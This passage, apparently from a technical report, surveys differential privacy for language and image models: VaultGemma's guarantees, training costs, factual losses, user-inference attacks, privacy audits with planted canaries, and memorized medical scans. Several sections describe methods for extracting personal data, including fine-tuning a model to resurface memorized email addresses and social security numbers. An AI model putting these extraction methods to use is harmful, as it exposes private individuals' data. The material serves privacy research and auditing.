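The researchers also tested for memorization with about a million samples from the training data. They prompted the model with 50 tokens and checked whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10 percent of the text changed. They found no memorized passages, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorized some. The test covered a small part of the roughly 13 billion training sequences, and it measured whether the model repeated wording rather than whether it revealed facts.

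### What VaultGemma guarantees to an author

VaultGemma has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence may contain several short documents or part of a long one, so it doesn't correspond to a person or even a text. Sinha and colleagues sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times, but some as many as seven times. Each repeated sequence counts as a separate privacy unit under the guarantee.

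If someone's text appears in seven sequences, the general group privacy formula gives an epsilon of 14 and a delta of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. That epsilon would allow a worst-case observer to become almost certain that the text was in the data. At 13 or more sequences, delta exceeds 1 and the formula provides no guarantee. A 3,000-token article posted on five websites would reach that point, as would Ines Moreau's newspaper profile if it were posted on 30 websites.

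A tighter calculation would give a better result. Each sequence had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering a given batch, so several of one person's sequences would rarely appear in the same batch. The accounting that Charles and colleagues developed for user-level fine-tuning uses this, but Sinha and colleagues report only the guarantee for single sequences.

To guarantee every author an epsilon of 2, Google would have needed to know who wrote what, limit the number of sequences from each author, and probably add more noise. The scores in the table therefore better reflect the capability lost by protecting a page of text than by protecting a person.

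A year later, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still used VaultGemma as its reference example of a model pretrained with differential privacy. Private fine-tuning has reached larger models. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports that the company has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines.

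### Slower training

Private training also takes more computing resources per example. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch, while DP-SGD has to measure every example's gradient before clipping it. Programs can find the lengths of these gradients without storing them all, but this still takes a lot of memory. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, note that the extra memory per example grows with the square of the sequence length or of the model's width, whichever is smaller. To reduce it, they estimate each gradient's length from random measurements and include the estimation error in the privacy calculation. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on long documents, their method worked as well as the standard one and used much less memory.

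Researchers disagree about how much slower private training has to be. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that DP-SGD took six times as long as ordinary training for a 3-billion-parameter model, while McKenna and colleagues expect only a modest overhead with carefully written software. The 2026 paper also describes per-example clipping as incompatible with common software that splits a model across many chips. Google's work on larger models suggests that developers can overcome this incompatibility. VaultGemma avoided it because the whole model was small enough to fit on each of the 2,048 chips.

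### Why rare knowledge goes first

In 2019, the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman offered an explanation of why accurate models often memorize. Real data has a long tail of cases that are individually rare but common as a group. Suppose a training set has a million examples, and a fifth of all cases belong to 200,000 rare kinds, each accounting for one in a million cases. About 37 percent of these kinds will appear exactly once in the training set, and those kinds will make up about 7 percent of the cases the model handles later.

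If other examples don't help with those cases, a model that learns nothing from single examples will get most of that 7 percent wrong. Nor can a model memorize only the useful single examples, because it has seen each one only once and can't distinguish a rare kind of case that will recur from a freak example that won't. Feldman concluded that a learner may have to memorize both to be as accurate as possible.

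When epsilon is small, differential privacy prevents a model from reliably learning a fact that only a few privacy units mention. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a fact correctly. If k privacy units mention the fact, training on them can multiply that chance by at most e^(kε), ignoring delta. For the model to be right half the time, e^(kε) has to be at least 500, so kε must be at least 6.2. With epsilon at 1, at least seven units have to mention the fact, and with epsilon at 2, at least four. These minimums follow from the definition of differential privacy, so better software can't lower them.

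Feldman's argument is strongest for isolated facts. A language model can often handle a rare sentence by combining grammar and vocabulary learned from many other sentences. This helps explain why VaultGemma kept more of its ability on some tests than on trivia.

### False statements

A model that hasn't learned a fact may state something false instead of leaving the fact out. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science that were newer than the model's pretraining data. They then gave the model the title of each of these newer articles and had it write the text. Another language model split the text into short claims and checked each one against the real article.

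| GPT-J model | Supported claims, AI | Supported claims, science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned, epsilon 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned, epsilon 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Fine-tuning with an epsilon of 8 did not make the model more accurate on the AI articles. Private fine-tuning at epsilon 16 kept less than a quarter of the improvement on AI and less than half on science. The differences are only a few percentage points, and the difference on AI at epsilon 16 was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged the results by topic.

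Human reviewers found a larger effect in a smaller sample. They checked claims from 30 AI-written articles, half of which had scored well in the automated test. In that half, the source text supported 54 percent of the ordinary model's claims and 32 percent of the claims from the model with epsilon 16. The automated checker's results often differed from the reviewers' judgments, so its exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but both methods found that the ordinary model's claims were supported more often.

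Some of the private models' mistakes were elaborate. Given the title "AlphaEvolve", the name of a Google coding agent, the private models described a video game with weapons and enemies. The ordinary model was also wrong, but it came closer by describing a scientific tool.

Standard measures of language quality can miss this problem. Private models often had lower (better) perplexity on the science articles than the ordinary model, even though they made fewer correct claims. The comparisons of user sampling and example sampling described earlier measured perplexity or loss, so they don't show how much each method reduced the model's factual knowledge.

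Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise flattens a model's predictions. A model that has learned a date well gives almost all the probability to one number, while a noisier model spreads it over many, so it produces wrong dates more often. They found this flattening in the fine-tuned models and also demonstrated it in a simple model that only counts which word follows which. That model produced more false statements as they added more noise to the counts.

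Private pretraining had a larger effect. The researchers tested VaultGemma on the same AI and science articles and on a random set from Wikipedia. They compared it with Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B, which has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma but was trained on the same data mixture.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
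| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

The science articles all appeared after 2020, so GPT-2, released in 2019, could not have trained on them. VaultGemma probably did, yet it was hardly more accurate on them than GPT-2. It did much better than GPT-2 on the AI articles, many of which are about products that did not exist in 2019.

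### How many repetitions a fact needs

Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact has to appear in the training data for a model to learn it. They invented statements such as "the capital of zephyria is mordath". Each statement appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass through the data, for 15 passes. They trained two versions of GPT-2, one already pretrained and one starting from random weights. A fact counted as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50%.

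Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30, it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even after 900 repetitions in total. The model that started from random weights needed 30 repetitions per pass at an epsilon of 1,311 and learned nothing at stricter settings. For the pretrained model at 1,311, the paper gives both 7 and 30 as the number of repetitions needed, and the difference is unexplained.

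The model lost far more capability than differential privacy requires. At an epsilon of 13, the definition allows a model to learn most such facts from a single example, but this model failed with 60 examples. The extra loss comes from how DP-SGD trains, so better methods might reduce it.

The experiment's setup also probably exaggerates the problem. The training set had only about 580 sentences and the batch size was 64, conditions under which McKenna and colleagues' results suggest private training does very badly. A large developer could use batches thousands of times bigger, so these figures are not estimates of how many web pages must contain a fact for a model to learn it. They do support the narrower conclusion that more noise raises the number of repetitions needed and pretraining lowers it.

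### Small groups

Noise can also affect some groups of people more than others. Suppose a batch of 1,000 examples has 500 in English and 10 in a small regional language. With C at 1, the English examples can together push the weights by at most 500 and the regional ones by at most 10. The noise is the same for both, so it can drown out what is particular to the smaller language while barely affecting English.

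Clipping makes the difference worse, because it takes away much of the extra influence that unfamiliar language gets from its larger gradients.

Ramesh and colleagues cite a series of studies that found unequal losses of this kind, starting with work on classifiers by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov in 2019 and later extending to language models. Other researchers have proposed training methods that give more weight to the group with the worst results. These can narrow the gap, but a model still can't learn a detail that only one or two people supply. People with unusual records are also the most likely to have their data memorized, so those who gain most from the protection may also get the least accurate results.

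Caps can have a similar effect without any noise. Suppose 200 enthusiasts wrote almost everything online in a regional language, 5,000 posts each. A cap of 50 posts per author would leave 10,000 of their million posts. A major language with 10 million authors and 20 posts from each would lose nothing. A developer could set a higher cap for the smaller language, but its authors would then have less protection.

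### Public figures

A cap on documents about each person would remove the most material about the people users are most likely to ask about. The Hubble experiments give a rough idea of the effect. A model could supply missing details from a biography that appeared 16 times in 100 billion tokens. A biography would have to appear 2,400 times to be equally common in a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. A cap of 50 documents per person would allow only about 2 percent of that number, even for a prime minister.

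This is only an estimate, and it may be too pessimistic because larger models memorize text after fewer copies, and varied documents can teach facts better than identical ones. Still, a cap low enough to protect private individuals would probably leave a model with large gaps in its knowledge of politics and history.

Limiting each author instead of each subject would avoid most of this loss, but it would give weaker protection to private people whom others write about.

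People may disagree about whether these limits make an image generator worse. A generator that can't draw a particular politician is less useful to a satirist, but also to someone who wants to fake a scandal.

### Private image generators

Researchers have trained diffusion models with differential privacy since at least 2023, and Gao and colleagues review this work. Dockhorn and colleagues used DP-SGD and improved it by adding several different noise patterns to each picture, then averaging the resulting gradients before clipping. The averaging adds no privacy loss because clipping still limits each picture's influence, just as it does when a program averages many posts from one user. But each training step adds to the privacy loss, so for a given noise level and sampling rate, a fixed epsilon limits the number of training steps.

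Ghalebikesabi and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained generator privately, and its artificial images were good enough to train accurate image classifiers. This is useful for a hospital that wants to share artificial scans, but it doesn't test how good the images look, since a slightly blurred scan could still teach a classifier to recognize a disease. Later researchers made private fine-tuning more efficient by working with compressed versions of images or changing only a small part of the pretrained model.

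Gao and colleagues studied the best accuracy that any private method could achieve. A diffusion model learns a function called the score, which tells it how to change a noisy image to make it more realistic. For n examples with d numbers each, and under a standard assumption about smoothness, the lowest possible worst-case error is roughly the larger of

n^(−2/(d+4)) and (nε)^(−2/(d+2))

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is the error without privacy, and the second is the error that privacy adds.

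With a million examples, 10 numbers per example and an epsilon of 1, the error term from limited data is 0.14 and the term from privacy is 0.10, so the shortage of data matters more. Lowering epsilon to 0.1 raises the privacy term to 0.15 and makes privacy the main limit. Accuracy improves very slowly with more data in both cases, because halving the data term takes 128 times as many examples and halving the privacy term takes 64 times as many.

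A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the formula would require an impossible amount of data, with or without privacy. Ordinary image generators work because photographs have far more structure than the worst case. The theory therefore explains why complicated data is hard to learn privately, but it can't predict the quality of privately generated photographs. The researchers' experiments used artificial data and a US health survey.

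All these guarantees normally apply to single images. Hiding hundreds of photographs of one person would require more noise or a cap on how many are used, and image quality would probably suffer further.

### Public pretraining and its critics

The most common way to reduce the loss is to pretrain on public data without differential privacy and use it only for fine-tuning. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) tried this at the software company JetBrains. They took a 4-billion-parameter model trained on public code and fine-tuned it to complete the company's internal code.

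| Model | Text overlap with the correct code | Rating by a language model | Longest matching run of lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69.3 | 0.676 | 0.532 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 75.3 | 0.753 | 0.643 |
| Fine-tuned with privacy | 74.8 | 0.730 | 0.613 |

The private model kept 92 percent of the improvement on the first measure and about 70 percent on the other two, using only 80,000 examples compared with the ordinary model's 8 million. The smaller dataset makes the result more impressive, but it also means the experiment can't separate the effect of noise from the effect of having less data.

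The epsilon was about 30, so the formal guarantee is very weak. It also covers only one training example at a time, although a programmer may have written thousands. Grigorenko and colleagues defend the high value by arguing that training with it still stopped most of the practical attacks they tried.

Public pretraining doesn't always make private fine-tuning work. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* describes an attempt to teach a pretrained 3-billion-parameter model which of two answers people prefer. With DP-SGD at an epsilon of 16, the model learned almost no preference, and changing the clipping limit from 0.1 to 100 made no clear difference. The paper proposes a rival method, so its authors have some reason to emphasize the failure, but they found similar results with two other models.

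Sinha and colleagues object that private fine-tuning doesn't erase personal details the model memorized in pretraining. Calling such a model "private" can therefore create a false sense of security, especially if anyone can download the weights and search for memorized text. McKenna and colleagues add that developers often collect web data without people's explicit consent.

Experiments can also overstate the benefit of public pretraining if the supposedly private test data was already on the web. Ramesh and colleagues used newer articles to avoid this. They found that private fine-tuning did little harm to a model's recall of facts it had already learned but made it worse at learning new ones. Private fine-tuning may therefore work almost as well as ordinary fine-tuning for teaching a model a company's writing style, but much less well for teaching it the contents of the company's files.

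### Looking facts up

Another option is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents for each question and gives the relevant passages to the model. A model with a strong privacy guarantee could use an encyclopedia this way to answer questions about obscure places or prime ministers. This wouldn't increase epsilon, because the encyclopedia isn't part of the protected data. Corrections would also be easier, since deleting a passage from the collection is much simpler than removing it from a model's weights.

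Retrieval from private records is harder to protect. If the program gives a patient's file to the model, the answer can repeat it word for word, even if the model was trained with a privacy guarantee. The developer could add randomness to each answer, but the privacy losses would add up over many questions. Ramesh and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem. They also cite Joo and colleagues, who found that adding privacy protection to answers based on retrieved documents made false statements more common. The cause again seems to be flatter predictions, which make the model rely less on the retrieved passage.

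## Testing whether a limit holds

An extraction test checks whether a model can repeat a particular passage. Testing a limit on one person's total influence is harder, because that person's examples may have changed the model in combination even if it can't repeat any of them. Researchers either look for traces of the person in a finished model or plant invented examples in the training data and measure how reliably they can detect those examples.

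### Recognizing a user from new writing

*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker can find out whether a developer fine-tuned a language model on a particular user's data. The attacker doesn't need any text from the training data, only a few other samples of the user's writing. To check whether a model was fine-tuned on Ines Moreau's data, an attacker could use forum posts she wrote after the developer collected the data.

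The attacker computes the probability of each post under the fine-tuned model and under a reference model that didn't train on her data, such as the same model before fine-tuning. With m posts, the score is

(1/m) · Σ ln(fine-tuned probability / reference probability)

If one post is four times as probable under the fine-tuned model as under the reference model, and another is equally probable under both, the two terms are 1.39 and 0, and the score is their average, 0.69. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that Ines was in the data. Dividing by the reference probability corrects for generic text, which any language model predicts well. The attacker learns only that she took part, but that is sensitive if, for example, everyone in the dataset has the same rare disease.

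The researchers fine-tuned a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters on text from some users and left others out. They held out a tenth of each user's text for the attack. The table gives the chance that a random user from the training data scores higher than a random user from outside it, so guessing would give 50 percent. For CC-News, each "user" is a website.

| Dataset | Users | Median examples per user | Attack success |
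|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 136 | 279 | 88% |
| CC-News | 2,839 | 87 | 66% |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 | 144 | 56% |

A single email per person was enough to detect users with 73 percent success on Enron. Users are easier to detect if they supply a large share of the data or write differently from everyone else. Both were true of the Enron senders, since there were few of them and their emails contained names and signatures. To test the effect of a signature, the researchers inserted a short phrase into every document from certain users. A five-token phrase raised the success rate on CC-News from 63 to 69 percent, and a ten-token phrase raised it on Reddit from 56 to 65 percent.

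### How well common limits stopped the attack

Clipping each example's gradient without adding noise had no effect. The gradients of users with an inserted phrase were about as large as other users' gradients, so clipping didn't shrink them more.

About 11 percent of the CC-News articles had exact copies from the same website. Removing the copies lowered the attack's success rate from 65.7 to 59.1 percent. But the attack worked best on the Enron data, which contained no duplicates.

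Capping the number of documents per user had a larger effect. For CC-News users with an inserted phrase, the success rate fell from 77 percent with 100 documents each to almost chance level with 5. The researchers reduced only these users' documents. A cap of 5 on every website would leave about 2 percent of the articles, so this protection is practical only for a developer with very many users.

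Kandpal and colleagues also trained on the Enron emails with example-level differential privacy.

| Measure | No privacy | Epsilon 32 | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 88.1% | 67.9% | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| Users detected with 5% false positives | 27.9% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 11.8% |
| Users detected with 1% false positives | 4.4% | 10.3% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Loss on new text | 2.43 | 2.67 | 2.71 | 2.77 |

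The attack became less successful on average, but in the third row it detected more users with the privacy guarantee than without it. If half of the 136 senders were in the training data, that is a rise from 3 people to 6 or 7, which could be chance. Even so, the result shows little benefit from a guarantee that made the model noticeably worse.

### Exposed patients behind a reassuring average

An attack that barely beats guessing on average can still work almost perfectly against a few people. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured the risk to individual patients in seven clinical datasets. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, then compared the models' confidence on each record with and without its patient in the training data. They scored each patient by their most exposed record. In every dataset,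 a small group of patients was highly exposed even though attacks did little better than chance on average.

In a collection of skin photographs, the attack succeeded at least 95 percent of the time against none of the patients when the model was small, and against about one in ten when it was much larger and pretrained. Kandpal and colleagues had found no difference between language models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, but they compared only averages. Small groups were often more exposed. In emergency department records, the share of patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, was more than twice as high among the most exposed 1 percent of records as in the whole dataset.

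Knolle and colleagues attacked models that make diagnoses and were trained with record-level differential privacy at an epsilon of 1. For some patients, the attack's success exceeded the limit that the guarantee sets for a single record. The proof still holds because all of a patient's records entered or left the training data together. The attack needs at least part of the patient's actual record. They expect the method to work on generative models, but training hundreds of those would take far more computing power.

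### From an attack to a lower bound on epsilon

An attack can also show that a claimed epsilon is wrong. Let S be the set of models for which the attack gives the answer "present". The probability of that answer is the true positive rate (TPR) when the person's data was in training and the false positive rate (FPR) when it wasn't. The definition of differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, which rearranges to

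ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 40 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. Ignoring delta, the ratio is 8, so epsilon is at least ln 8, or about 2.1. If the developer claimed an epsilon of 1 for the same privacy unit, something must be wrong, because that guarantee allows a true positive rate of at most 13.6 percent at this false positive rate. The answer "absent" gives a second bound. The attack gives that answer 95 percent of the time when the target is absent and 60 percent of the time when it is present, so epsilon is at least ln(0.95/0.60), or about 0.46. The auditor reports the larger bound.

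Both rates are estimates from a limited number of trials. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of user-level privacy, therefore puts the lowest plausible true positive rate and the highest plausible false positive rate into the formula. With 100 trials of each kind, 40 true positives and 5 false positives give a lower bound on epsilon of about 1.0 at 95 percent confidence. With 1,000 of each and the same rates, the bound is about 1.7. Even an attack that made no mistakes in those 2,000 trials would show only that epsilon is at least 5.6, so an audit of this size could not contradict a claimed epsilon of 8.

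### Planting examples and users

To measure these rates, an auditor needs data that is sometimes in training and sometimes not. Auditors usually invent this data and call each planted item a canary. They can train many models with and without one canary, but this takes a lot of computation. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) mentions an earlier method that needed thousands of training runs. In newer audits, they create many different canaries, include or exclude each one at random in a single training run, and then try to tell which were included. One model can then provide a thousand trials, though auditors have to account for the canaries affecting one another.

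Planting ten copies of the same canary makes it easier to detect, but the resulting bound applies to all ten together. By group privacy, a bound of 2.1 for the group implies a bound of only 0.21 for one example. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) criticizes earlier audits that planted several distinct canaries without making this correction, which made their bounds too high.

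A low bound may mean only that the auditor chose weak canaries. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a way to design canaries that are easier to detect. In tests on an image classifier, they produced bounds several times higher than in earlier work, although the gains were less consistent at an epsilon of 1, where noise hides most of the signal.

Testing a guarantee for each user requires a planted user with a whole set of examples. *Canaries in the Bank* does this for private evolution, a method that makes synthetic data from noisy counts. Even when the planted user is in the pool, they take part only with a set probability. The auditor estimates how much the results vary without the planted user, then uses separate trials to set the detection threshold before the final test. Otherwise, the auditor could pick whichever threshold happened to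 give the highest bound. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023) addresses user-level audits of training on people's devices, which most earlier methods were not designed for.

Outsiders can rarely run such audits without the developer's help. They could publish invented pages and test whether later models had learned from them, but they wouldn't know whether the developer had collected the pages or removed them as duplicates.

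### Looking for copies of patients' scans

Hospitals would like to share artificial scans in place of real ones, which is safe only if the artificial scans aren't copies. For *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024, published in a journal in March 2026), Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues trained diffusion models on knee and brain MRI, heart CT and chest X-rays. The training sets ranged from 242 to 10,000 scans, and each model generated as many images as it had trained on.

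The researchers also trained a network to give similar embeddings to an image and its flipped, rotated or slightly altered versions. They counted a training scan as memorized if its similarity to the closest generated image exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold so that only 5 percent of training scans had a match that close among real scans the generator hadn't trained on. On average, the models had memorized 37.2 percent of the training scans, and 68.7 percent of the generated images were copies.

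False alarms explain only a small part of this. For chest X-rays, the method flagged 32.6 percent of the training images but 5.9 percent of images from outside the training data. Two experts each accepted 44 of 50 randomly chosen X-ray matches as copies, most with small structural differences. But the datasets were small, and in some experiments the model trained on them thousands of times, so the percentages don't apply to large image generators. When the researchers increased the X-ray dataset from 5,000 to 20,000 images, the memorized share fell from about 54 to 18 percent, although the number of memorized images rose.

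Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) tested the detectors themselves in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*. They made a generator memorize brain scans by duplicating images, training for longer and giving each scan a unique caption. Comparing 2,195 real scans with 65,850 generated ones gave 144.5 million pairs, and three experts labeled 8,780 of those pairs. The table shows the share of exact copies each detector found when the images were aligned and after small changes such as flips, slight rotations and contrast shifts.

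| Detector | Aligned | Slightly altered |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM, a standard pixel-based measure | 77.7% | 0% |
| Method based on SSCD | 49.6% | 3.4% |
| Dar and colleagues' method | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| DeepSSIM, the team's earlier detector | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSSIM++, their new detector | 68.6% | 58.5% |

DeepSSIM++ finds fewer exact copies than DeepSSIM but raises far fewer false alarms. The result for Dar and colleagues' method is surprising, because the method found at least 80 percent of the copies in their own checks. Scardace and colleagues retrained the method on their own data and kept its rule for setting the threshold. That rule may work badly for aligned brain slices, which look similar even when they come from different people.

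In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) planted artificial features, such as a medical device pasted into a chest X-ray. One classifier looked for the feature in generated images, and another checked whether the rest of the image matched the original patient. The models usually either omitted the feature or reproduced the whole training image with it. In one test, 20 X-rays with unusual written reports shared a planted feature. Prompting with those reports produced the feature in 195 images, 180 of them copies of training images. When the feature was attached to a common report instead, it never appeared.

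### What a null result shows

An extraction test that finds nothing covers only the prompts, passages and matching rule used. Random sampling can also miss rare failures. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen passages can be extracted, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. VaultGemma's test extracted none of about a million passages, but if that sample was random, up to about 39,000 of its 13 billion sequences could still be extractable at the same confidence level.

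A model may have memorized an image even if no copies appear among its outputs. Dombrowski and Kainz trained a model on 7,001 chest X-rays and found no copies of a planted image in 30,000 outputs. They would have expected about four if the model reproduced every training image equally often. They then measured how much noise they could add to the planted image before the model stopped restoring the original. The model scored 0.72, close to the 0.75 scored by a second model, which was trained on 875 X-rays and had reproduced the image 47 times. The first model could apparently still restore the image but was unlikely to generate it from random noise. The researchers warn against treating a failure to detect memorization as a privacy guarantee.

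An audit can disprove a claimed epsilon but can't confirm it. If the claim is 1, a lower bound of 3 disproves it, but a lower bound of 0.2 leaves it open because a better attack might produce a bound above 1.

### When the code differs from the proof

A differential privacy proof applies only to the procedure it describes. The privacy accountant calculates epsilon from the settings the developer enters, without checking the running code. If the program divided the noise by a batch size of 1,000 twice instead of once, the noise would be a thousand times too small, but the reported epsilon wouldn't change.

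*Debugging Differential Privacy*, a case study cited in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025), used an audit to show that an open-source training program did not meet its claimed guarantee. Rounding can also invalidate a privacy proof. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a standard noise generator can produce only certain values. Ilya Mironov showed that the last digits of a noisy statistic can therefore reveal the original number. His attack was on published statistics, not trained models.

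Sampling is a more common problem. Charles et al. and Chua et al., for example, shuffled their data but calculated epsilon as if they had drawn each batch independently. With independent draws, an example might appear several times, or not at all, in the equivalent of one pass through the data. Shuffling uses every example exactly once per pass, so an observer is less uncertain about each example's part in training, and the true epsilon can be higher than the reported one.

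An audit with a planted user can detect errors in clipping, noise or sampling, but it will usually miss errors in attribution, because the auditor knows which examples belong to that user. To test the protection Ines gets, an auditor would have to plant an invented person with two accounts, a profile copied across many websites and a relative who mentions the person's surgery in chatbot conversations.

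## Fine-tuning after release

Audits and extraction tests examine a model as its developer released it, but companies and hobbyists often fine-tune released models on their own data. A differential privacy guarantee still holds after fine-tuning as long as the new training doesn't use the protected data again. Deduplication and caps have no such guarantee, and fine-tuning can bring back information that a model seemed to have lost. Limits on the original training also can't stop someone from fine-tuning the model on new material about a person.

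### Why a differential privacy guarantee survives

Under the post-processing theorem, if a training procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, then so does that procedure followed by anything someone does with the trained model without going back to the protected data. This includes fine-tuning the model, compressing it, merging it with another model or querying it any number of times.

To prove it, take two neighboring datasets D and D′ and any set S of final results. Let T be the set of all models that f turns into a result in S. The final result is in S exactly when the trained model is in T, so

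Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality in the middle is the definition of differential privacy applied to T. The definition holds for every set of models, so it holds for T whatever f is. If f involves random choices, such as the order of the fine-tuning examples, the argument holds for each outcome of those choices and therefore for the average over them.

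Suppose a developer trains a model with an epsilon of 1 on data that includes a three-digit locker code from one of Ines Moreau's posts. The released model declines to answer questions about codes, so an extraction test finds nothing. Even if someone then fine-tunes it to answer every such question with three digits, the earlier limit of 2.7 in 1,000, plus delta, still applies. Fine-tuning can therefore raise the measured leakage, but not above the proven limit.

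The limit on how much Ines's forum account can shape the model still holds if an attacker fine-tunes the released model on a thousand other members' posts from the original dataset. Those posts are the same in D and D′, which differ only in Ines's posts, so the fine-tuning procedure f can use them without weakening the limit.

Post-processing, such as fine-tuning, doesn't strengthen a model's privacy guarantee. A fine-tuned version of VaultGemma keeps the original's epsilon of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so someone whose text fills many training sequences is no better protected than before.

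### When the order or the data changes

The theorem no longer applies if the fine-tuning data includes the protected data. Suppose a company fine-tunes VaultGemma on forum posts that include a sequence from the pretraining data. If the company uses differential privacy with an epsilon of 1 for each sequence, this adds to the pretraining epsilon of 2, for a total of 3 by composition. If it fine-tunes without differential privacy, that sequence loses its guarantee, although other sequences keep theirs. The company usually can't check for overlap because it would need a searchable copy of the original training data.

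Private fine-tuning also leaves unprotected whatever an ordinary base model has already memorized, such as Ines's newspaper profile.

The effect of private fine-tuning can be difficult to measure. When Szep and colleagues fine-tuned models on discharge summaries from a Munich hospital, differential privacy with epsilons between 2 and 8 cut the number of patients' names the models produced by more than 60 percent, the largest reduction of any method they tested. A cut that large would leave fewer names than the models produced before training on the records, so less memorization can't be the whole explanation. The private models sometimes produced repetitive text, which would also lower the count.

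In these tests, two other methods generally balanced privacy and performance more consistently. One was unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it hadn't trained on certain data. The other trained the model to prefer text with the personal details masked. However, the attackers could only send prompts. Both methods change how a finished model responds, and someone with access to the weights could try to change it back.

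### Information that seems to be gone

A model may fail to produce a person's email address because the address never had much effect on its weights, or because it learned the address and then stopped producing it after training on other material. An extraction test can't distinguish these cases, but fine-tuning sometimes can.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, considers it well established that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorized earlier. Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and got it to output passages from *New York Times* articles. Chatbots seldom recite training text in standard extraction tests because developers train them to behave as assistants, and the fine-tuning was meant to weaken that training.

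Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *The Janus Interface*, did something similar with personal details. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through the same kind of service on ten real pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron data, then asked for the addresses of 1,000 other people. The model got 699 right. The researchers put the cost of such an attack at under $20.

Many Enron addresses follow a standard pattern, so a capable model could learn the pattern from ten examples and guess the rest. The researchers acknowledge that this may inflate their results. They therefore also tested GPT-2 models that they had trained on private data and then on Wikipedia articles until the models appeared to have forgotten the private data. Fine-tuning on 30 real pairs recovered up to 35 percent of the Enron addresses, but only 3.7 percent when the researchers excluded addresses at the company's own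 domain. In another dataset, it recovered up to 2.1 percent of social security numbers, far more than a model could get by guessing nine-digit numbers from usernames.

To find out why this works, the researchers compared the internal activity of a small GPT-2 model at different stages. Training on Wikipedia had changed how the model represented the pairs of names and addresses, mostly in the last layer. Fine-tuning on 0.1 percent of the pairs largely restored the last layer's representations, even for pairs that weren't in the fine-tuning data. This suggests that the model still contained much of the information but no longer turned it into the right output.

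### Recovery without real records

The Janus attack requires a few real records, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sleeping Secrets* that an attacker may not need any. They used models that had learned 3,000 pairs of names and addresses based on the Enron data and had then been trained on Wikipedia articles, which made them recall fewer of the addresses. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 50 of its own guesses at people's addresses. The table gives the share of 100 target addresses that each model produced. For comparison, the last column gives results for fine-tuning on 50 real pairs that didn't include the targets.

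| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on its own guesses | Fine-tuned on real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23% | 40% | 46% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42% | 63% | 66% |
| GPT-2 Large | 55% | 72% | 77% |
| OPT 1.3B | 21% | 30% | 70% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| Qwen3 4B | 40% | 53% | – |

Recovery rose by 6 to 21 percentage points. Some of the guesses used for fine-tuning were correct target addresses, which could explain part of the gain. The researchers therefore repeated the test on two of the models, using the names of invented people, and checked that none of the guesses matched a target. Recovery still rose from 42 to 57 percent for GPT-2 Medium and from 55 to 69 percent for GPT-2 Large.

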